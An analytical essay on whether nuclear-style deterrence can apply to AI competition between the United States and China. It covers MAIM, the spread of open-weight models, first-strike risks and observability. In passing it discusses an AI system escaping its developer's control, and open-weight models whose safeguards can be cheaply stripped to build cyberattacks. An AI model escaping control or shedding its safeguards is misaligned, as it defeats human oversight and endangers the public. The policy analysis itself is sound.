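Civilian AI is also hard to separate from military AI. A power station can run without bomb-grade fuel, so a country that starts making such fuel reveals something about its plans. But Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that the same AI system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. This is a problem for MAIM, under which governments would leave ordinary AI services alone and threaten only projects that aim at dominance.

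### Who decides, and who does the harm

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and millions of people could die within the hour. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares this authority with that of the people who run the leading AI companies. They too can make a dangerous decision more or less alone by releasing a model. But any harm comes later, when other people use the model for their own purposes, and neither those users nor the company leaders need to work for a government.

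Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are leading American policy astray, including the comparison with the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Unlike the original project, which had one customer and no commercial competitors, today's AI developers have many of both. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A crash programme would also put speed first, while Gibbons wants the government to have more time to deal with the threats.

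Private control of AI makes threats and signals harder to interpret. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania on how the race might affect relations between states. In one essay, the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that companies have their own timetables and motives, so a commercial misstep could cause a crisis that no government wanted. For example, a company might start an unusually large training run to please its investors, and Beijing might take it for an American bid for dominance. Washington could truthfully say that it had not ordered the run, but that would not reassure Beijing much if Washington also could not stop the company.

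### How far the models have spread

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers, and the developer cannot take it back.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report with the most detailed recent evidence on how far Chinese open-weight models have spread. The committees examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese models for customer service, programming and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026).

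IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and uses Chinese models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with its guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and it would need about six months to replace one of them. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer or has a contract with one, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use these models.

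The report's findings on hacking are more worrying. In September 2026 an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company under American trade restrictions, could build complete cyberattacks by itself. It did so about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

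The committees want American companies to stop depending on these models, as the title of their press release shows (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026), so their account of Beijing's motives deserves some caution. The figures for Airbnb and DoorDash are more reliable because they come from the companies, but nearly all the use they describe is harmless. The hacking results matter most here because, if they are right, an ability that an American developer thought too dangerous to release became available to everyone within half a year. South Korea could threaten the person who attacked its banks if it knew who that was. Threatening DeepSeek or Zhipu would come too late, because the models are already on other people's computers.

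### Five risks and the actors behind them

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and deterrence suits some much better than others. Here is who would act in each case, whether anyone could threaten them, and whether the harm would fall on both sides.

| Risk | Who acts | Can others threaten the actor? | Is the harm shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Armed forces under a government | Yes | Mostly not, unless it leads to a war neither side wants |
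| Cyberattack | States, criminals and individuals | States, if the victim can identify them; others mainly through the police | Partly, since attacks can spread |
| Biological misuse | Individuals, small groups and states | States, yes; people willing to die, no | Yes, if the disease is contagious |
| Economic dominance | Companies, with help from governments | With tariffs and export controls, but hardly with war | No |
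| Loss of control | An AI system, after mistakes by its developer | The developer, yes; the system, probably not | Yes |

Military AI is closest to the nuclear case because a government gives the orders, its rivals know whom to hold responsible, and a threat only has to prevent the weapons' use, not their development. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed to the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers, because an invading army has to cross open ground where better sensors can find it. If Fearon is right, AI will strengthen deterrence by denial.

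Cyberattacks are harder to deter. In the same collection, Karl Mueller notes that an attacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide tend to do less damage. Each capable model that anyone can download increases the number of possible attackers. Denial is more useful against them than punishment, because repairing a flaw in a program stops every attacker who would have exploited it.

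The difference between states and individuals is even larger for biological weapons. A state that released a contagious disease might infect its own people and would invite retaliation, so Fearon worries less about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. If AI let everyone make and release a deadly pathogen, Fearon thinks it is obvious that more than one of 8 billion people would do it. Even one willing person in a hundred million would mean 80 people, and some of them would not care about being punished.

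It is less clear how much AI adds to this danger. Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew whether the risk was real or hypothetical. Fearon notes that terrorists would still have to make a pathogen and, unless it spread by itself, find a way to spread it.

Deterrence theory hardly applies to economic dominance. Deterrence prevents an act, but a country grows rich through millions of sales and inventions, none of them an act of aggression. Rivals can restrict trade, as the United States has done with chips, but a threat to go to war over another country's growth rate would be hard to believe. It would also lack the promise of restraint that Schelling thought every threat needed, because no government could say how much growth it would accept before attacking.

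Other harms may come from so many people that no one person is responsible. Fearon expects AI to make propaganda more effective and to deepen public distrust, which weakens a government's ability to act. Thousands of people may contribute to this, most of them in ways too small to punish. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), therefore compares AI with nuclear winter instead of nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would ruin harvests and starve people in countries that nobody had meant to attack.

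### Deterring the developer instead of the accident

A threat works by changing the consequences someone expects from a choice. Nobody chooses to have an accident, so a threat cannot prevent one directly. An AI system that has escaped control may make choices, but to deter it, a government would have to know the system's goals, be able to obstruct them, and give a credible assurance that it would not obstruct them if the system complied. If the developers had understood the system that well, they would probably not have lost control of it.

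The developer, however, chooses how long to test a system and whether to release it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection that competition was already affecting these choices in 2025. Leading companies gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did. Brundage accepts that better methods partly explain the shorter testing, but points to known faults that companies did not fix before release.

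Penalties could influence such decisions if companies are fined for skipping safety tests, not only for causing disasters. Suppose, using invented figures, that proper testing costs a company 10 and reduces the chance of a disaster from 5 to 1 per cent. If the company pays a fine only after a disaster, testing saves it 4 per cent of the fine on average, so the fine has to exceed 250 to make testing worthwhile. But a company worth 100 can lose at most 100, so testing saves it at most 4 on average, and it skips the tests. If inspectors instead fine companies for skipping the tests, and catch half of those that do, any fine above 20 makes testing worthwhile.

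A foreign government usually cannot fine the company, but it can pressure the company's government. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes countries responsible for what their companies do in space. Under a similar rule for AI, other states could hold a few governments responsible instead of dealing with dozens of developers. The rule would do much less about the people who use a model after its release.

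Nuclear weapons could also go off by accident, and the superpowers did not rely only on threats to prevent this. According to Klyman and Piliero, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These are coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from using a weapon. A country is safer when its enemy's weapons have good locks, and it may also be safer when its rival has good methods for controlling AI. However, Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner. Unlike a lock on a warhead, a better method of controlling an AI system might therefore make it more tempting to deploy.

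### Why numbers matter

Suppose each actor has an independent 5 per cent chance of taking a reckless step, such as releasing a very dangerous model. With two actors, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. With five it is 23 per cent, and with 20 it is 64 per cent. A balance that depends on everyone's restraint therefore gets weaker as more actors join, even if each newcomer is as careful as the rest.

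Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, found that one actor may take a harmful step even when all the actors want what is best for everyone. In their model, each actor estimates the value of a step and takes it if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error. If the step's true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one actor takes the step is about 50 per cent with four actors and 97 per cent with 20. The risk grows because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and that actor's error is likely to be larger in a larger group.

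Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was feeding the Cold War. Readers still couldn't build a bomb because they had no plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone who downloads an AI model needs only a suitable computer to run it.

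Bostrom and colleagues show that actors who understand the curse can reduce it by demanding stronger evidence before they act. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, works this out for scientists who each have to decide whether to publish a risky paper. A scientist's choice makes a difference only if all the others stay silent, and their silence suggests that they think the paper is harmful. But if everybody always stayed silent, their silence would not be evidence of harm, and each scientist would go back to trusting their own judgement. In equilibrium, they publish only some of the time.

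The essay gives the case of 15 scientists who each judge correctly 75 per cent of the time whether a paper is harmful. If each follows their own judgement, a harmful paper has a 99 per cent chance of being published. In equilibrium they are more cautious, and a scientist who thinks the paper is good publishes it with a probability of about 15 per cent. By the essay's formula, this lowers the chance that a harmful paper appears to about 43 per cent. A majority vote that all 15 abide by lowers it much further, to below 2 per cent.

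AI developers are less likely than these scientists to learn from each other's restraint. A company that sees no competitor selling a kind of system cannot tell whether the others think it is dangerous or just haven't finished it. Companies also profit from being first, so they have a reason to act on weaker evidence.

However, the calculations assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. AI companies use similar methods and read the same research, so they may all be right or wrong together. If 20 actors always made the same choice, the chance of a reckless step would be 5 per cent, the same as for one. The real figure is probably between 5 and 64 per cent, unless one company's recklessness makes the others more reckless, as happened among the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment.

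### Why a lead in several fields may not settle

Most of the earlier models also describe the race with a single number, such as the size of one side's lead. In practice, one country might have better frontier AI models and the other better drones or more factory robots. The game Colonel Blotto illustrates how this could affect a balance. Two commanders secretly divide their forces among several battlefields. The side that sends more units to a battlefield wins it, and the side that wins more battlefields wins the game.

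Suppose that each commander has six units and there are three battlefields. Dividing the units equally, as (2, 2, 2), loses to (3, 3, 0), which wins the first two battlefields. That loses to (4, 0, 2), which wins the first and third, and (4, 0, 2) loses to (0, 3, 3). No allocation is best, because the two weakest battlefields in any allocation hold at most four units between them, so an opponent with six can always put one more unit in each. If AI competition resembles this game, a side that can see how its rival has divided its resources always has a reason to divide its own differently.

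The game still has an equilibrium if the players choose at random. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) points out that this is true for any number of units and battlefields, because the game is finite and zero-sum. In the example, a commander can assign 4, 2 and 0 units to the battlefields in random order. This strategy wins at least as often as it loses against any enemy allocation, and if both commanders use it, neither can gain by changing.

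But this kind of stability requires each side to keep its allocation unpredictable, because a commander who sees the enemy's allocation in advance can always beat it. A balance of terror instead requires each rival to see roughly what the other has. A country also can't move its chip factories and data centres from day to day to stay unpredictable.

The result also depends on the rule that one extra unit wins the whole battlefield. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) considers a version in which sending more units only improves the chance of winning, and that version does have equilibria without randomising. If each side's chance of winning a battlefield equals its share of the units there, (3, 3, 0) wins an average of 1.2 battlefields against (2, 2, 2), which wins 1.8. Dividing the units equally is then the best reply to an opponent who does the same.

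This is a problem for the critics. Horowitz and Kahn say that the value of AI rises by degrees. If so, small differences in each field should bring small advantages, which is closer to the version in which a fixed division of resources can be stable. Blotto's units can be in only one place, while a better general-purpose model might help a country in every field at once. Both games are also zero-sum, so they leave out the common interest in avoiding disaster on which Schelling built his theory.

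### Why the nuclear balance held anyway

The best reply to the critics is that nuclear competition also had many dimensions. The superpowers competed in bombers, missiles, submarines, warning systems and defences, and neither led in all of them. The balance held because, in most of these fields, a lead brought little benefit once both sides could retaliate after a surprise attack.

A small change to the Blotto game shows the effect. Suppose the third battlefield stands for submarines, and a side with at least one unit there cannot lose, whatever happens elsewhere. Each commander then puts a unit on the third battlefield, and every game ends in a draw however they divide their other five units.

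Fearon illustrates this argument with North Korea, which has a tiny economy and a population 7 per cent the size of the United States'. Before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, and America's thousands of extra warheads and much larger economy have done little to change that. On this view, an American or Chinese lead in drones, cyber operations or economic growth would matter, but would not let either country conquer the other. The argument fails if AI can take away a rival's ability to retaliate.

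The number of important actors may also be smaller than the critics suggest. When Horowitz and Kahn wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's most advanced chips with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominated the design of those chips. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together had more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power in 2024. Brundage argues that governments can locate the most advanced chips and check frontier systems, even though they cannot check every AI system. If the reckless step is building a superintelligence, only a handful of companies could soon take it, and nearly all of them are answerable to Washington or Beijing.

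Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary, because China has strong reasons to copy the technology and slightly older models are good enough for most purposes. The evidence on hacking supports them, suggesting that a few actors may continue to hold the most advanced models but keep each dangerous ability to themselves for only a few months. Governments have some control over how quickly an ability spreads, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A delay would give hospitals, banks and software companies time to prepare, but it would not make the eventual users easier to threaten.

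Hatz defends the nuclear comparison even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use the vocabulary of deterrence to say exactly which condition for deterrence is missing, and a nuclear policy that would fail for AI is still a useful warning. One of Hatz's examples is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead, and China could well see an American plan for AI the same way.

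The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other for decades but came to agree that other countries should not get the bomb. Fearon thinks that Washington and Beijing might share a similar interest in keeping AI-designed pathogens out of private hands. That interest would be harder to act on, because scientists everywhere would benefit from the same tools and inspectors would struggle to tell forbidden research from medicine. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Pennsylvania collection, doubt that the two governments could manage such controls alone. Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of states and leading companies that would set standards to keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Companies would have a reason to join if membership gave them access to government contracts and profitable markets.

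## Whether winning the race would overturn nuclear deterrence

MAIM and Tan's preemption model both assume that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage. That is doubtful while the loser can still retaliate, as Fearon's example of North Korea suggests. A state would therefore probably have to take away a nuclear power's second-strike capability to dominate it.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways an attacker could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the missiles that survive. AI might help with each of these directly, and might also make them cheaper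 by speeding up military research.

| What AI might provide | What would have to be true for retaliation to fail | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking of submarines and mobile launchers | The attacker can locate all of them at the same moment and destroy them within minutes | Use decoys, netting and jamming, or attack satellites |
| Missile defence | Interceptors stop nearly every warhead that survives the first strike | Add decoys and warheads, or deliver bombs by torpedo |
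| Cyberattack on command systems | No launch order gets through, and no crew can fire without one | Keep separate networks, deep bunkers and orders written in advance |
| Faster military research | The attacker builds new systems faster than the rival can counter them | Build more weapons, catch up in AI, sabotage the leader or negotiate |

### Finding every weapon at once

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines, which make very little noise compared with the sea around them. According to Winter-Levy, submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide underwater.

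*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes how AI could make nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missile launchers easier to find. In some conditions, a moving submarine leaves a wake on the surface that radar satellites can detect. Satellites with lasers could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method would keep a submarine in view for long, so underwater drones would have to follow it, and better AI would let them do so without human guidance. The same radar satellites could search for mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.

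Many of the countermeasures are cheap. Armies can hide launchers under netting or in tunnels, move them at night and drive decoys around. Navies can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, AI could help the side that hides as much as the side that searches. It could, for example, insert false images into a satellite feed or control drones that imitate a submarine.

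The attacker also needs a near-perfect success rate against each target. Suppose a country has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker has only a 33 per cent chance of destroying all 110. To have a 99 per cent chance of destroying them all, it would need a success rate of about 99.99 per cent per target. A missed submarine could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

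However, the chances may not be independent. A sensor that could see through the whole ocean would expose every submarine at once, making the attacker's odds much better than this calculation suggests. But the attacker would be relying on a single detection method, and a type of decoy that worked against it in one place might work everywhere.

A temporary advantage has a precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Even then, it could not have found them all at once.

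### Stopping the missiles that survive

An attacker with a good missile defence doesn't need to destroy every enemy weapon, because it can intercept those that survive. The ABM Treaty addressed this danger. But even a weakened retaliation is hard to stop. A missile from Russia or China would travel at about 20 times the speed of sound and reach the United States in less than 30 minutes. If 20 warheads survived the first strike and the defence had a 90 per cent chance of stopping each, two would get through on average. The chance of stopping them all would be only 12 per cent. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, the defence would have to stop each warhead 99.5 per cent of the time.

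AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but engineers would have to train it on data about the enemy's decoys. The enemy would try to hide this data and might make its missile tests misleading. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

Pimpale thinks AI could make missile defence affordable. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so a country can overwhelm its rival's defence for a tenth of what the defence costs. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, defence would become cheaper than attack. The country leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

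Decoys make this harder. If each missile released ten cheap decoys that the defence could not distinguish from the warhead, the defence would need eleven interceptors to stop it, costing $1.1 million, and the two sides' costs would again be about equal. Interceptors in low orbit also circle the Earth, so most are out of range of any given launch site at any moment.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production 31 to 51 per cent. If AI eliminated every cost except production, total costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of their present level. A tenfold cut would also require production to become about 70 to 80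 per cent cheaper.

Large savings are plausible. Pimpale gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. They can cost more than $100,000, though their parts may cost only a few thousand, because most of the price covers design and testing. But a tenfold saving seems optimistic without better robots, and Pimpale says the forecast does not require them.

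### Blocking the order to fire

Cyberattacks could work much faster than new satellites or interceptors, but outsiders can hardly judge how likely they are to succeed. Disabling a rival's command system even briefly might give an attacker time to hunt for the rival's submarines and launchers.

Nuclear powers have prepared for attacks on their command systems. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems within the American command system, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Delaney notes that governments can also cut their command systems off from outside networks. An attacker could not safely test its software on the real system, because its rival might discover the test and take it for the start of a war. The attacker would have to rely on a model of a network that its rival keeps secret.

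Blocking the order might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that, by most accounts, would have passed launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the general staff did not respond.

Delaney also considers a more speculative attack in which tiny drones jam missile launchers with small explosions, but expects that dozens of warheads might remain usable and that the victim would probably launch them.

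### How many surviving warheads are enough

Strategists disagree about how much it would be worth to destroy most, but not all, of an enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academic theorists think that if even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, they would devastate the United States, so destroying the other 90 per cent would achieve little. The American government has long favoured damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's retaliation could do. Supporters of this policy see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

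Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff can show why this disagreement matters. The table below shows how large the prize must be to justify a first strike, using the earlier figures of 10 for the investment and 1,000 for the harm from retaliation. The last column instead assumes that retaliation would be ten times as harmful.

| Chance of disarming the rival | Prize needed if retaliation costs 1,000 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 10,000 |
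|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 | 90,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 | 10,020 |
| 90% | 122 | 1,122 |
| 99% | 20 | 111 |

For a government that weighed costs and benefits in this way, deterrence would weaken steadily as AI improved the odds of a successful attack, and a large enough prize would justify attacking well before those odds reached 99 per cent. A few surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack only if leaders believe almost nothing could justify losing a few cities.

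There are good reasons to think leaders would hesitate to launch a nuclear first strike, even if AI seemed to make one feasible. They know what a nuclear attack does but can only guess how bad it would be to live under a rival's superintelligence. An American president would have to trust an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon, then launch hundreds or thousands of warheads based on that claim. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the public would not tolerate it.

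Pimpale argues that more accurate warheads could weaken this restraint. They can destroy silos with much smaller explosions, which might reduce deaths in the target country from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That would make a first strike less horrifying, but it would not reduce the danger from a submarine the attacker missed.

Even a state that could disarm its rival might not control it afterwards. The United States was technologically far ahead of North Vietnam and the Taliban but lost to both. Delaney distinguishes being able to defeat any rival from being able to do so at negligible cost. A state that could win only at a significant cost might leave its rival alone. The rival would then keep much more of the prize than the near-zero share that Tan assumes the follower gets.

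### Losing the ability to retaliate and fearing its loss

A government may act on the fear that it can no longer retaliate even if it still can. Lieutenant General John Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that an enemy's ability to find submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. A government could also make the opposite mistake, overrating its own tracking systems and starting a war that it expected to win. People often overestimate new technologies, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes periods of hype when this happens.

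In Schelling's game of surprise attack, vulnerable forces give both sides a reason to strike first. A country that has fallen behind in AI may be in a different position, because if its weapons are vulnerable but its rival's are safe, firing first would bring full retaliation. It has a better reason to adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, before anything has landed. It could also let junior commanders fire if they lose contact with the capital, or attack the satellites and data centres that threaten its weapons. Its rival would then have more reason to fear an accidental launch, and might strike first.

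Launch on warning is dangerous because warning systems produce false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet system reported an American missile attack, but the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and a 1 per cent chance of launching by mistake each time. Its risk of a mistaken launch over a decade is about 1 per cent. If more sensitive sensors produce a false alarm every two years, and shorter decision times raise the chance of launching by mistake to 10 per cent each time, the risk over a decade rises to about 41 per cent.

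*Against racing to AGI* describes three other ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely, besides giving states a reason for preventive war:

- AI-based intelligence could reveal where nuclear weapons are, or merely give a rival the impression that it had.
- Autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing a clear nuclear line, and could attack command posts very quickly.
- Military AI systems could give bad advice, as language models have in simulated crises, or speed up decisions until leaders had no time to telephone each other.

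None of these requires an attacker to be able to find every weapon. According to the paper, well-designed AI systems might also make military decisions more reliable. The West Point essay similarly describes two possible effects of widespread deception. Governments unsure of the nuclear balance may build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but they may also hesitate to strike first because they cannot trust their information.

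So far, the United States does not seem to be relying on AI for nuclear operations. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon is more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. But the Stanford researcher Herbert Lin, cited in the West Point essay, observes that such promises often don't make clear whether they also cover early warning.

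The United States and China would distrust each other even without AI. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, explains that Washington regards damage limitation as a sensible use of its superior forces, while Beijing sees it as evidence that the United States is preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. American scholars have added to this concern by debating whether their country could disarm China. Washington, meanwhile, worries about a Chinese nuclear build-up that Beijing has not explained. Because Beijing already fears a disarming strike, it is likely to interpret American progress in AI as preparation for one.

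There is also little arms control left to limit the reaction. New START, the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and never covered China. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three countries now want to upgrade their arsenals, including by deploying more strategic weapons. Zhao sees little prospect of new agreements soon.

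Without these limits, a worried country can more easily protect its ability to retaliate by building more weapons, but its rival may think it is preparing to attack. Hiding weapons also has risks. Winter-Levy points out that crews are more likely to have accidents if they drive launchers faster to avoid detection.

### Whether a lead of months would grow or fade

The strongest evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

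According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

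This makes it more credible that automated AI research could produce rapid progress. But METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, which are very different from finding submarines. It also studied only one company in depth, so its estimate does not show whether the United States is increasing its lead over China.

Public estimates of the performance gap between American and Chinese models vary. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6 per cent in June 2026, compared with 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of about 3 per cent. But in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown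 on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

These figures can all be right, because a difference of a few per cent on a test might take weeks or many months to close. Public tests also leave out unreleased models, which matter most if the leader is using them to do its research.

The figures also don't measure how well China could do alone. In a December essay on the forum LessWrong, *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) distinguish what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, data and staff from what they gain through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of the developers' progress depends on American technology, they may stay close while they have access to it and fall behind quickly once they lose it.

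A lead can become much more valuable without getting longer if AI speeds up research. Suppose that China is six months behind and that AI speeds up research by the same amount in each country when it reaches a given level of AI. China then stays six months behind, but if progress is twice as fast as before, those six months contain what used to be a year of progress. If it is ten times as fast, they contain five years' worth.

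Whether a lead in AI becomes decisive depends on how quickly the leader can use it. If the United States needed three years to build the satellites, drones and interceptors its AI had designed for a first strike, and China were six months behind in AI, China would have equally good AI two and a half years before they were ready. It could use that AI to design countermeasures. But Delaney notes that China has less computing power, so it might not keep up even with equally good models.

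Some advantages would arrive faster. An AI system that could find launchers in data the United States had already collected would not require new satellites, and China might not learn about it in time to respond. AI-assisted cyberattacks could also appear suddenly. Winter-Levy regards the contest as one between how fast AI progresses and how fast threatened states adapt. On this view, intelligence analysis and cyberattack are more likely than missile defence to create a dangerous temporary opening. An attacker would still need time to test the systems, revise its plans and persuade its leaders to act.

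*Against racing to AGI* also questions whether any single advance would be decisive. AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A follower can often catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to advance, and may be able to steal the leader's models. But if automated research kept speeding up and the leader could protect its models, the leader could get many levels ahead within a few months.

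### What would settle the question

The best evidence on whether submarines can be tracked would come from realistic exercises, in which a navy tried to follow its own quietest submarines for months while their crews used decoys and jamming. If it never lost track of one, a disarming strike would look much more feasible, though a rival might use different tricks. If it regularly lost track of several, such a strike would remain infeasible even with excellent information about launchers on land. Navies would keep the results secret, so outsiders might have to infer them from changes in how countries deploy their submarines.

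Missile defence would need tests against many warheads at once, with decoys the defenders had not seen before. Its cost would be easier to track than its effectiveness. If Pimpale is right, American satellites and interceptors should become much cheaper over the next few years, while comparable Chinese products should not. If prices fall in both countries, or if the savings are mostly in design and administration, the leader would have less of an advantage.

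To assess the speed of AI, researchers would need to know how many months Chinese developers take to match the best American models, including unreleased ones, on tests that neither side has trained for. A growing delay would suggest that the lead was helping the leader get further ahead. A constant delay would be harder to interpret, because each month would represent a larger gap in capability as progress accelerated. Researchers would therefore also need to measure how long the leader took to turn a better model into a working weapon, and how long its rival took to counter it.

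## Whether rivals can see what they need to deter

A threat can deter only if the state making it can tell when to carry it out. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, and seismometers could detect underground nuclear tests. When photographs weren't enough, inspectors could take measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off, because their warheads were arranged differently.

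Outsiders can also see parts of an AI project. Large data centres take up land, give off heat and use as much electricity as a city, and chip sales leave records. This evidence shows how much computing power a rival has, but not how the rival is using it. A rival could use the same data centre to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next. Algorithms, model weights and the share of research that AI systems do are almost invisible from outside, yet they largely determine how close a project is to superintelligence. Fujimoto and Benz add that even looking inside a model would not settle the question, because methods for interpreting models don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

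Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that poor observability is the main weakness of MAIM. Arnold's best example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which came out in January 2025, cost far less to develop than comparable American models, and surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. R1 shows that counting chips can mislead, but it only narrowed the American lead, so it doesn't show that a state could reach superintelligence with little hardware. Washington learned about R1 because DeepSeek released it, and a state seeking dominance would not release its model.

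Arnold also expects the United States to see less of China's AI progress than China sees of America's. American companies have weak security, while Chinese companies work closely with a government that can monitor its citizens for spies. American analysts can at least study the many models that Chinese companies publish.

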